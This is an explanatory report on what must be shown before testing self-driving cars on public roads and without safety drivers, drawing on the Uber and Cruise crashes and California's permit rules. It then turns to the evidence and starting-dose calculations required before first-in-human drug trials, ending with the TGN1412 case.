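3. After another written test and a closed-course assessment, the driver works on public roads under supervision.

AVSC advises trainers never to inject faults on public roads. The advice is sensible, since a driver who misses a deliberate fault could kill somebody. But it limits the most direct test of a safety driver to the track, where drivers are on their guard.

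The consortium also bans personal electronic devices for the driver and recommends two people in the car during early testing. It suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving as a baseline. A company should monitor and record the driver's state, and either issue live warnings or review the data periodically. The monitoring system has to be mature technology that the company has tested before road testing begins.

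Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in the safety of self-driving cars, thinks every company should at least meet J3018. But his *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024) criticizes the standard for including little measurement of whether the safety driver reduces risk. He thinks it rests on an implicit assumption that training will make the test acceptably safe. A 2018 crash in Arizona had already given reason to doubt that assumption.

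### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The road was dry and lit, and the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on an established test route, with an operator behind the wheel.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The timeline below adds details of the investigation from Streetsblog USA (2019) and *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

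| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| After 5.6 | The classification changes repeatedly, among vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system plans to steer around her as if she were not moving |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent |
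| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the car begins a controlled slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |
| Afterward | The operator brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software mishandled their signals. It never classified her as a pedestrian because, as Streetsblog USA quotes from the investigation, its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". *Blind Spot* reports that the system also reset its tracking each time the classification changed. The successive positions of somebody walking steadily across a road show where she is heading, but the software kept discarding them and so failed to predict that she would enter the car's path.

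Two design decisions then kept the car from braking hard. The first was "action suppression", which IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes as a one-second delay before planned braking. Uber's engineers had added it to address a real problem, because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently, but the delay used up most of the 1.2 seconds left before the crash.

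The second decision concerned crashes that the car could no longer avoid. The NTSB found that the design ruled out emergency braking just to make such a crash less severe, and relied on the operator instead. By a rough calculation, emergency braking would have cut the speed at which the car hit Herzberg from 39 mph to about 23. This assumes that the car was traveling at 40 mph with 1.2 seconds left, and that the brakes took 0.3 seconds to act and then slowed it at 0.7 g, which is hard braking on a dry road. She might still have died, but people survive being hit at the lower speed much more often.

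The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had set these to switch off whenever its own system was driving, and had not fully replaced their functions. The investigators concluded that this had removed a layer of protection. Uber later made the Volvo features available during automated driving.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked away for long periods throughout the trip. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

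When the system first detected Herzberg, the car was roughly 350 feet away. A car travelling at 45 mph and braking at 0.7 g stops in a little under 100 feet, so the operator could have waited about four seconds before braking and still have stopped in time. When the alarm sounded, the car was about 12 feet away. That was too late for a warning to help, so relying on the operator could work only if the operator was already watching the road.

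The company had made the operator's inattention both more likely and more dangerous. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two operators to one (Fortune, 2019). A new tablet interface had made monitoring simpler, but the investigators found that removing the second operator still increased the demands on the remaining one. The cut also left her without a colleague who might have told her to put her phone away.

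Uber's cars had cameras pointing at the operators, so the company could check afterward whether they had followed the rules, but the NTSB found that it rarely did. The testing unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, according to Fortune. The NTSB listed poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also faulted Arizona for having no safety-focused process for approving such tests.

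### Which precondition Uber had not met

One answer is that, before it went near a public road, the car should have been able to recognize pedestrians wherever they cross. A cheap track test, with a dummy and a bicycle crossing a closed road at night, might well have revealed the changing classifications within a few runs. The hazard was also foreseeable. The city counted 66 pedestrians along that stretch of road in one day in June 2018, although a musical event nearby had probably raised the number.

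China's list includes pedestrians crossing the road, so an examiner there might have caught the problem. But a car can pass such a test if the pedestrian always uses a crosswalk. California's rule would arguably have required Uber to simulate people crossing outside crosswalks, since such crossings were among the conditions on its route, but Uber would have made that judgment itself.

But every prototype has gaps of this kind, and developers use supervised tests partly to find the ones they missed. The NTSB accepted that a system under development will have limitations and fail at times. Its investigators reasoned that the risk those limitations pose depends on the other protections around the test.

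Uber had therefore not met the more basic precondition of effective supervision. It had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, delayed its own and removed the second operator. Each decision may have had a reasonable explanation, but together they left one person as the only protection against a class of errors. Nobody had shown that this person, or her colleagues on other shifts, watched the road reliably enough to provide that protection, although Uber could have checked this in its own camera recordings.

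Uber told the investigators that a later version of its software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But Uber was assessing its own product on a case it already knew about. The later version would have had other gaps, and the operator would still have had to brake for pedestrians it failed to recognize.

California's current rules would have required Uber to describe its safety management, which might have exposed how little it had. The rules on drivers would have helped less, because the NTSB found that the operator's licensing, experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash, and neither was fatigue or drug use by the operator.

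### Whether a safety driver can be the safeguard

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, at the University of Southampton, measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control of an automated car in a simulator at highway speed. The car prompted them to take over when there was no emergency, and in some runs they were reading. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A trained safety driver who is watching the road should respond much faster than someone who is reading, and the drivers in the study had no reason to hurry. Still, the slowest times are a reason to avoid designs in which the car handles everything until it sounds an alarm.

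Attention is probably the harder problem. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. A street gives a driver much more to look at than a clock face does, but Mackworth's subjects had something to report many times an hour, while the driver of a good prototype may wait weeks for a dangerous error. AVSC suggests a break after two hours as a baseline, but if attention fades at a similar rate in a test car, it will drop well before then.

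AVSC recognizes that drivers have to stay vigilant for longer as the technology improves and failures become rarer. However, it recommends two people for early testing, when errors are frequent enough to keep one person alert. The second person may be more valuable later, when the first has stopped expecting failures. AVSC does say that monitoring the driver may become more important as the system matures.

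A developer therefore has to judge the driver and the car together. In the expected-harm model, suppose better software cuts the dangerous errors in a test from 50 to 5, but the share that drivers catch falls from 99% to 80%. The average number of uncaught errors then rises from 0.5 to 1, so the test is twice as dangerous even though the software makes a tenth as many dangerous errors. These figures are invented, and nobody can say in general whether fewer errors will make up for drivers catching a smaller share of them. But the car's improvement alone doesn't show whether the test has become safer.

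The safety driver's attentiveness and ability to respond to faults also need to be measured separately. Tests with faults on a closed course can measure how often an attentive driver responds correctly, and cameras on the road can measure how much of the time the driver is attentive. If drivers catch 99% of faults on the track but look away for 5% of the time on the road, and catch nothing while looking away, they will catch about 94% overall. They would miss about six times as many faults as the track result suggests. This is only an estimate, because people can look at the road without taking it in.

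Counting takeovers on the road is a poor substitute for either measurement. The California DMV used to require companies to report every time the automated mode was switched off, but it dropped that requirement because the count included routine and precautionary interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. A cautious driver who took over early and often would have made the car look bad. Under the new rules, companies must report only those takeovers made in response to failures that prevent the system from driving reliably. This count is a better measure of the car, but it is still a poor measure of the driver, because a driver who fails to notice an error doesn't take over.

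Certification can help with skill. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (July 2026) sets out how approved examiners can certify test drivers' abilities, so a company hiring safety drivers would not have to rely on its own training alone. But an exam measures what drivers can do on the day they take it, and the Tempe operator's knowledge and experience were not the problem.

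For the engineer in Las Vegas, a reasonable minimum is a driver who has passed unannounced fault tests on a track, and live monitoring that has been shown to work. It also seems wise to keep a second person in the car and the trips short until there is some evidence of how well drivers stay attentive in real traffic. If the monitoring shows a driver repeatedly looking away, the company has to be willing to stop the trip, not just record the lapses.

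The equipment needs the same scrutiny. Koopman wants the emergency stop button and every other takeover function to meet ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. He doesn't ask this of the whole prototype, which is still being developed. This distinction is useful because it applies the strictest engineering to the parts the test relies on for safety and leaves the developer free to change the rest.

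A good result for a driver and car applies only to both as they were when tested. AVSC calls for pre-trip checks to be repeated after any change to the crew, the vehicle or the trip, and for the driver to be told about new software before driving with it. Suppose an update stops the car from hesitating at intersections. The ride is better, but a driver who had learned to use that hesitation to check for cyclists now has a second less to do it.

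## What more must be shown before the safety driver is removed?

The Lucid cars began driving around the San Francisco Bay Area without safety drivers in November 2026. Until then, the safety drivers had made it reasonable to test an imperfect car on the road. If they had been catching 99% of the software's dangerous errors, and nothing else catches them now, the software must make one-hundredth as many of those errors for the test to be as safe as it was.

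A safety driver does many things besides correcting errors. The driver steers to the shoulder when a computer fails, makes way for a fire engine, and gets out after a crash to see who is hurt. Once the seat is empty, the car and the company's remote staff have to do all of this. Months of supervised testing may have produced hardly any evidence that they can, because the driver was always there to do it.

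### Fallback without a driver

Section 227.42 of the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* sets the conditions for driverless testing. A manufacturer must certify that its car meets SAE level 4 or 5, which means the system provides its own fallback, at least within its design domain.

The manufacturer must also describe two kinds of stop. In the ordinary kind, the system detects a problem and brings the car to a minimal risk condition. If one camera fails, for example, the software can probably still find the shoulder and stop there. The other kind, a "failure mitigation strategy", is for failures so serious that the system can't reach a minimal risk condition. If the main computer loses power, the driving software stops running, so a simpler backup has to brake the car where it is.

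The section requires only a description of these stops. An engineer would want to test them on a track by cutting power to one component at a time, at every speed the car will reach on the road. Repeating the test in the middle of a turn would also be worthwhile, because a car that stops "where it is" could end up across two lanes.

The car also needs a communication link to remote staff. The manufacturer must monitor the link continuously over a redundant network and explain what the car will do if the link fails or degrades. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which accompanied the first version of the rules, adds that the safety case should give the average and maximum delays on the link and explain how the manufacturer tested its operations under those delays. Delay matters most if somebody is steering remotely. At 30 mph a car travels 22 feet in half a second, so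 with a half-second delay, a remote driver would see a child step off the curb only after the car had moved 22 feet closer.

Remote drivers must meet much the same licensing standards as safety drivers. Remote assistants, who only advise the car, need a valid license and training for each type of request they handle. The department planned to issue each assistant a permit but dropped the idea, partly because assistants change jobs often and partly because the car keeps control of the driving. Dropping the permits seems reasonable as long as bad advice cannot override the car's own collision avoidance. The developer should test this on a track by having an assistant tell the car that a blocked lane is clear.

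### The rest of California's driverless permit

Before applying to test without a safety driver, a manufacturer must complete a minimum number of autonomous miles with one on public roads, throughout the domain where it wants to test.

| Vehicle | Miles before a first driverless permit | Miles before expanding the permit |
|---|---|---|
| Light vehicle | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicle | 10,000 | 10,000 |
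| Heavy truck | 500,000, up to 400,000 of them outside California | 250,000, up to 200,000 of them outside California |

Truck companies can count miles driven in other states only if the conditions were the same or comparable and the companies file the reports California requires. Light vehicles must drive all their miles in California, because the department considers places like San Francisco unusually complex.

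The right-hand column applies when a manufacturer wants to make any of seven changes, such as adding a new area, a new type of road, different hours or a top speed more than 15 mph higher. New driving software is not one of the seven. A company could therefore earn its permit with one version of the software and then use a heavily rewritten version in driverless tests, without repeating the miles. The department records the software version when a company applies, but describes this as only a marker in time, because versions change so often. Requiring 25,000 miles for every update would probably stop companies from fixing faults quickly, but the department could at least make them repeat the tests whose results the update might change.

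The application must report the previous year's system failures, collisions and hard braking. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) at a rate of more than half a g for half a second or longer. The manufacturer must state what the system identified as the reason for braking, which can be "no recognized object". These reports could reveal a car that often brakes for nothing, which is dangerous when another vehicle is close behind. But the requirement covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so it leaves out many of the city streets where robotaxis encounter pedestrians.

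Section 227.42 sets no maximum for any of these events. The department can ask for more information, and can refuse a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk. However, Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, notes that the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk", so a company cannot know in advance how many failures are too many. Without a fixed limit, the department can consider how serious each failure was, but two reviewers with the same data might reach different decisions.

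The remaining requirements mostly concern what happens after a car stops or meets an emergency crew. The manufacturer must describe how staff will deal with cars that have stopped in a minimal risk condition. It must publish instructions for firefighters and police on how to approach the car, disconnect its power and free its passengers. Since 1 July 2026, companies applying to test light vehicles have also had to certify that staff who know the car's situation will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

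Officials can also send an electronic message telling a company to keep its cars out of an area, such as the streets around a burning building. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. That limit applies to giving the instruction, not to the cars' departure, so a company could meet the rule while a car stuck in traffic is still in the way of a fire engine ten minutes later. A developer should run a drill and time how long the last car takes to leave.

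The California DMV dropped some of the most informative requirements before its rules took effect. The 2025 proposal would have made manufacturers state the distances at which their cars recognize emergency vehicles, and report the methods, results and number of their tests. According to the DMV, commenters objected to having to identify every variety of emergency vehicle, so the final text only requires a manufacturer to certify that the system is designed to detect and respond to them as traffic law requires. That certificate describes the system's design and doesn't measure its performance, although the department calls the approach performance-based. The department also dropped a requirement to state how many people would retrieve stopped cars, where they would be and how quickly they would arrive, because the answers vary from day to day.

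A developer can still hold itself to the stricter versions. For example, it could take an afternoon to test how the car responds when a fire engine drives up behind it on a closed road, with the siren on and a bus blocking the view.

### What 50,000 miles prove

The department based its minimum of 50,000 miles on the testing data of companies whose earlier applications had succeeded, not on a target for crashes or injuries. The department says it will not rely on mileage alone.

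If a car drives 50,000 miles without a certain failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure happens less than once per 16,700 miles on average. Human drivers crash far less often than that. American police recorded about 6.1 million crashes in 2023, or roughly one per 530,000 miles driven. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, estimates that there was about one death per 83 million miles in 2024.

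The next table shows how likely a car would be to drive 50,000 miles without a police-reported crash at different multiples of the average human crash rate.

| Crash rate compared with human drivers | Crashes expected in 50,000 miles | Chance of no crash |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.09 | 91% |
| 10 times as high | 0.94 | 39% |
| 32 times as high | 3.0 | 5% |

A car that crashed ten times as often as people do would still have a good chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. The comparison slightly understates how often human drivers crash, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so each car is in a crash more often than once per 530,000 miles. Even after correcting for this, 50,000 miles would be far too few.

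Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death is 5,500 times California's minimum. Although reported crashes are much more common than deaths, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet must still drive about 65 million miles to show that it has 20% fewer of them than human drivers, rather than just no more.

A clean record with a safety driver on board reflects the car and driver together, however many miles it covers, so somebody has to estimate what the car would have done alone. In 2020 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, published results from 6.1 million automated miles in Arizona, nearly all of them with a trained operator on board. The cars had 18 collisions or other contacts. Waymo then simulated what would have happened if the operators had not taken over, and found another 29, more than half of the combined total.

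This sort of simulation relies on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. If the simulated cyclist always swerves out of the way, the car will look safer than it is. The simulation still gives a better estimate than assuming that every takeover was unnecessary.

The required mileage can still reveal common failures, such as misreading one type of temporary sign every few hundred miles. It can also show whether the developer's simulator is realistic. If the simulator predicts five hard stops per 1,000 miles and the car makes twenty on the road, the developer has reason to distrust the simulator's crash predictions too.

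Mileage can also give some idea of how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. Suppose a company sorts 200 takeovers by cause and finds that 12 of the causes came up only once. The statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, published a formula for estimating the chance that the next takeover will have a new cause. It divides the number of causes seen once by the total number of takeovers, which gives 12/200, or 6%. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort the causes, and it doesn't measure the risk of injury, but a company could track whether it falls. If it is still 6% after another 50,000 miles, the car is probably not ready to drive without a safety driver.

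The rule requires testing throughout the design domain, but section 227.42 sets no minimum mileage for each condition. If only 2% of the 50,000 miles are in rain, that is 1,000 miles, and driving them without a failure shows only that failures in rain happen less than once per 333 miles. The developer could collect more miles in rain or limit driverless testing to dry days at first.

### Why California replaced disengagement reports

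For years, the public judged California's test fleets mostly by their disengagement reports, which counted takeovers and which the state has now dropped. The counts depended on the route as well as on the driver's caution. A company that tested on empty suburban roads would report fewer disengagements than one that tested downtown, even if its car was worse.

The California DMV originally meant to keep a version of these reports, but it says the industry collectively opposed expanding them. The narrower rule that replaced them covers only takeovers after a malfunction or degradation of the system. Companies must report all of those takeovers, even if their simulations suggest there would have been no crash.

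The change removes a lot of noise but may also remove some important events. When Uber's car failed to recognize Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian in Tempe, its sensors worked and its software ran as written. If an alert driver had taken over in time, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned and leave the event out of its report. The department could disagree, and its reporting form has a category for software issues, but it would first have to learn of the event. Before removing the driver, a developer should therefore record every takeover, including those it doesn't have to report, and investigate the ones in which the car was about to do something dangerous.

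The new rules also require monthly reports of immobilizations, which state how long a driverless car was stuck in a traffic lane, whether it was on railway tracks and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. These reports should be more informative about a driverless service than disengagements are, but they begin only after the safety driver is removed. In supervised testing, the driver takes over when the car gets stuck and drives on. To measure the problem earlier, a company could have its safety drivers wait for a minute on quiet streets to see whether the car and a remote assistant can get it moving again.

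### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, gives an unusually detailed account of how the company makes this decision. It describes twelve criteria for approving a release, including the predicted risk of collisions, performance in collision-avoidance tests, and how often cars get stuck and hold up traffic. Waymo applies the criteria to each new version of the software, which fills the gap that California's permit leaves.

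For the collision-avoidance tests, engineers put the software into simulated conflicts, such as another car running a red light. They take these situations from records of human crashes, earlier road tests and experts' ideas about what could go wrong. They then compare the software with a model of a human driver who is sober and always watches the road. This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

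In 2022 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo applied this method to 16 reconstructed fatal crashes, with the software driving the car that had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model driver avoided ten of the crashes and the software avoided twelve. A difference of two crashes is weak evidence that the software is better than an attentive person. But the test covers fatal situations that a fleet might not encounter in 50 million miles, and engineers can repeat it whenever the software changes.

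Waymo has usually let employees ride without a safety driver before it lets the public do so. In San Francisco, employees began these rides in March 2022, and the public followed later. Employees can report a strange maneuver in technical detail, and they know what they have agreed to. Their rides also test situations that don't arise in an empty car, such as a passenger opening a door in traffic.

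By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. By the company's own comparison, they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is much stronger evidence than any test before the driver was removed could have provided, but it is too little for a useful comparison of death rates, because human drivers would average only one or two deaths over that distance. Waymo could collect this evidence only after removing the driver, so it based that decision on the simulations and supervised miles, which did not catch every fault that later appeared in the service.

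### Tesla and Aurora

In June 2025, Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car but had no steering wheel. In January 2026, it began giving some rides with no employee on board. Tesla had not published acceptance criteria comparable to Waymo's, so outsiders had little way to know why it considered the cars ready.

By then Tesla's customers had driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software, which could reveal rare failures that no test fleet would find. But the customers chose where to use the software, ran many different versions of it, and took over for reasons that Tesla could not always know. California requires a company to drive 50,000 miles with an autonomous system under a permit for testing with a safety driver. The customers' miles would not count toward that total because the customers remained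 responsible for the driving. Tesla held such a permit but reported no autonomous test miles in the state from 2020 to 2024.

An employee in the passenger seat provides only part of the supervision that a safety driver does. The employee can stop a car that is about to enter a flooded street, but cannot steer it away from a cyclist. A developer who uses this arrangement should measure which errors the employee can still catch. In California, the arrangement would need the driverless permit, which applies whenever there is no driver in the driver's seat.

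In the spring of 2025 Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for trucks, began hauling freight without a driver on a single route, between Dallas and Houston, after completing a safety case for it. By then its trucks had driven about three million supervised miles, six times the minimum California later set for heavy trucks. A fixed highway route makes a safety case easier, because engineers can examine every ramp and construction zone on it. But a loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car, and stopping in a lane is far more dangerous on a 65 mph highway than on a city street.

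Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, which was concerned about prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora said the observer would not drive. The episode suggests that a safety case for the driving system may not satisfy the manufacturer that built the brakes and steering, so it would be wise to get the manufacturer's agreement before the first driverless trip.

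Both companies began in Texas, which then had no permit comparable to California's. California did not allow heavy driverless trucks at all until April 2026, and had fallen well behind Texas and Arizona, according to CCJ. By Inside Global Tech's calculation, the new rules require a truck company to complete a million test miles, including 200,000 in California, before it can offer a commercial driverless service. The state's Teamsters union has promised to challenge the rules in court.

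### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the software's behavior. Exponent concluded that the system had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. The woman's legs were in view of one of the car's cameras, but the system had lost track of her. Exponent said that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

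After most failures, such as a broken sensor, a car is safer at the curb than in a traffic lane. Driverless cars that stopped in lanes had also become a nuisance in San Francisco, and NHTSA had opened an investigation of Cruise in December 2022 that covered such stops. The mistake was to pull over without first establishing whether someone was under the car. A minimal risk condition depends on what has just happened, and pulling over can reduce the risk after a sensor failure but be the most dangerous maneuver available after a collision.

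Mileage would almost certainly not have revealed this. In its recall notice to NHTSA, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of one happening in 50,000 miles is between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000. Even if one had happened, a safety driver would probably have kept the car still and got out to help, and the engineers might never have learned what the software would have done.

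The car's behavior after a collision therefore had to be checked before the driver was removed, and Cruise had overlooked part of it. Engineers could easily have put a dummy under a car on a closed course and watched whether the car tried to move, but thinking of that test was harder. One way to find such gaps is to list, for each kind of crash, everything a competent driver would do in the following minute, then ask who or what will do it when the car is empty.

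Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a crash like this one. Staying put can also be dangerous, for instance if a car has scraped its bumper on a railway crossing. A sensible default might be for the car to stay still until a remote assistant has checked the cameras and, if they cannot show what is under the car, until somebody has looked underneath. The developer would have to make and test exceptions for places like the crossing.

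California's new rules require a safety case to describe how the company will support the people involved in a crash, and they require that remote assistants be able to keep a stopped car from moving. But section 227.42 does not require a manufacturer to show that its car can detect a person underneath it. A remote assistant might not have helped in San Francisco, because the taxi moved again before anyone working remotely was likely to have understood what had happened.

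Cruise also failed to explain the crash properly. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than a hundred employees knew about the dragging before the company met state officials the next day, but that nobody pointed it out at the meeting. Cruise had planned to play a video without explaining it, and connection problems interfered with the video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Without a driver to interview, investigators depend heavily on the company's recordings, so a developer should be able to retrieve them quickly and willing to hand them all over.

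The department can now choose a milder response than suspension, such as ordering a company to put safety drivers back in its cars under certain conditions. The company could then keep testing at night, for example, while it fixed a fault that appeared only in the dark, but only if it still had trained drivers. California requires companies that test without drivers to keep their permit for supervised testing, but holding the permit does not ensure that their safety drivers stay in practice.

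## What must be known about a drug before the first person takes it?

Someone can brake during a supervised road test, but once a volunteer in a drug trial has swallowed a pill, doctors can only treat the effects. For drugs given into a vein, a slow infusion may be better than a quick injection because staff can stop it partway, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which sets out the EU's approach to first trials in people.

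Before the first dose, regulators want good reason to think that a drug will not do serious harm, and they leave proof of benefit to the trials. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, many because they turn out not to work.

### Evidence due at each stage

The main international guideline is ICH M3(R2), which a body of regulators and drug companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States completed in 2009. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted it in 2010 as *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials*. The table lists the main evidence that developers should normally have at each stage under the FDA's version.

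| Before | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The first single dose | Toxicity studies in two species, one of them not a rodent. Effects on the heart and circulation, the nervous system and breathing. A test for gene mutations. A laboratory comparison of how humans and animals break the drug down. |
| Repeated doses | Animal studies at least as long as the trial, up to six months in rodents and usually nine in the other species. A test for chromosome damage. |
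| Phase 2 | The full set of tests for genetic damage. |
| Phase 3 | A fuller account of how the body absorbs and removes the drug. Information on overdoses. |
| Approval for sale | Cancer studies, if patients will take the drug for a long time or there is a special reason for concern. |

The animal studies usually last at least two weeks, even for a short trial. Cancer studies can normally wait, presumably because a volunteer who takes a drug for a few days has a much lower risk of cancer than a patient who takes it for ten years. What must be known before a trial therefore depends on how much of the drug people will take.

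In the simplest kind of microdose trial, each volunteer receives no more than 100 micrograms in total. That amount must also be at most a hundredth of the dose that did animals no harm and at most a hundredth of the dose expected to have an effect. A single-dose toxicity study in one species is then enough, and the FDA does not recommend tests for genetic damage. The trial can show where in the body the drug goes, but not whether it works.

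The developer also has to know what the drug contains. The FDA's *Regulatory Flexibilities and Clarifications* lists the minimum manufacturing information for a first trial of an ordinary small-molecule drug. The list includes the drug's structure, a brief account of how the developer makes it, limits on impurities, and evidence that the drug will stay stable during the study. Injections also need sterility tests. The developer can leave the commercial formulation, the shelf life and the formal validation of its laboratory methods until later. In *IND Applications for Clinical Investigations*, the FDA estimates that companies could save up to 12 months by preparing only this minimum.

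Companies must describe any difference between the product they gave to animals and the one they will give to people. At very small doses, a volunteer may receive less than intended because some of the drug sticks to the container or the infusion line. If a volunteer receives half the intended first dose and seems to tolerate it well, the next increase is then twice as large as planned.

### Calculating the first dose

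The standard American method comes from the FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005). It starts with the "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose that causes no significant increase in harm compared with untreated animals. Suppose this level is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No-harm dose in rats | From the animal study | 50 mg/kg |
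| Equivalent dose in humans | 50 ÷ 6.2 | 8.06 mg/kg |
| Tenfold safety margin | 8.06 ÷ 10 | 0.806 mg/kg |
| Dose for a 60 kg adult | 0.806 × 60 | 48 mg |

The divisor of 6.2 reflects the fact that small animals usually tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than large ones do. The FDA assumes that the tolerated dose rises in proportion to the body's surface area, which is roughly proportional to weight to the power 0.67. Dividing by weight gives the dose per kilogram, so

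human dose per kg = animal dose per kg × (animal weight ÷ human weight)^0.33

For a 250-gram rat and a 60-kilogram person, the multiplier is 0.164, or about one-sixth. The exponent is debatable, since the highest tolerable doses of a set of cancer drugs scaled better with weight to the power 0.75, which would give about 12.7 mg/kg in this example instead of 8.1. The FDA kept 0.67 partly because it gives a lower starting dose.

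The developer repeats the calculation for the second species. If dogs tolerated only 9 mg/kg, dividing by 1.8, the factor for dogs, would give a human equivalent of 5 mg/kg. The developer uses the lowest human equivalent by default, so the first dose would fall from 48 mg to 30 mg. A developer can choose another species if there is good reason to think it resembles humans more closely for this drug.

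The tenfold margin is what the FDA calls a historically accepted value, and it was not derived from data. It allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and for harms that animals cannot report, such as a headache. The agency advises a larger margin when the harm seen in animals was irreversible, was hard to monitor or came without warning signs, when toxicity rises steeply with dose, or when no earlier drug has acted on the same target. Several of these conditions concern how severe a harm is and how easily it can be caught, as a car's preconditions do.

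The result is an upper limit, and the developer should also compare it with the dose expected to have a biological effect. The FDA noted in 2005 that this second figure may be a better guide to danger for some drugs, including monoclonal antibodies, which are proteins designed to bind to one target in the body.

### Raising the dose

Once the first group has taken the drug safely, the next group usually takes a higher dose. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, the trial's written plan must state the largest permitted dose increase between groups and the highest exposure that any volunteer may reach. Staff review each group's results before they treat the next group.

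The plan must also contain rules for stopping. In healthy volunteers, dosing stops if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, such as one that requires a hospital stay. It also stops if two people in the same group have severe reactions, even if neither reaction counts as serious. The developer may not give that dose to someone else to check whether the reaction was due to chance.

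The clinic also needs resuscitation equipment, staff who can use it immediately, and an agreement with a nearby intensive care unit about who does what in an emergency.

This caution is necessary because a small trial group is weak evidence of safety by itself. If six volunteers take a dose without a serious reaction, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk of one is still 39%. Confidence in the next volunteer's safety depends much more on the assumptions that harm grows with dose and that milder symptoms will appear before dangerous ones.

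### What the trials find out

Phase 1 trials typically involve 20 to 80 people and measure how the body handles the drug and how much people can tolerate. With patients, developers sometimes raise the dose until side effects become unacceptable. The European Medicines Agency considers this inappropriate for healthy volunteers, who normally receive only doses in the range expected to have the intended biological effect.

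In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take the drug. The developer looks for signs that it works and chooses a dose for larger trials. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in several hundred to several thousand patients.

Proof of benefit comes last because it requires so many people. Suppose a drug reduces a disease's death rate from 10% to 8%. A trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. No drug company could have that result before the first dose, just as no car company could drive 275 million miles on the road before its first road test.

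The developer still needs some reason to expect a benefit, such as laboratory evidence that the drug acts on its target. Otherwise the volunteers would be taking a risk for nothing. This evidence is often misleading, but the first trials are small, so few people are put at risk if the drug turns out not to work.

### London, 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukemia and rheumatoid arthritis. It switched on T cells, a type of white blood cell, through a receptor called CD28. Monkeys had tolerated doses of 50 mg/kg.

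On 13 March 2006, at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received 0.1 mg/kg of the drug and two others received a placebo. The staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart. Within about 90 minutes, all six men given the drug were ill. Their immune systems had released large amounts of signaling proteins, a reaction called a cytokine storm, and several of their organs began to fail. All six survived after intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

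The men's starting dose was one five-hundredth of the 50 mg/kg that monkeys had tolerated, far below the limit that the standard method would have set. For large proteins given into the blood, the FDA's guidance does not adjust the dose for body surface area, so the limit would have been the monkeys' dose divided by a safety factor of ten. That is 5 mg/kg, or 50 times what the men received.

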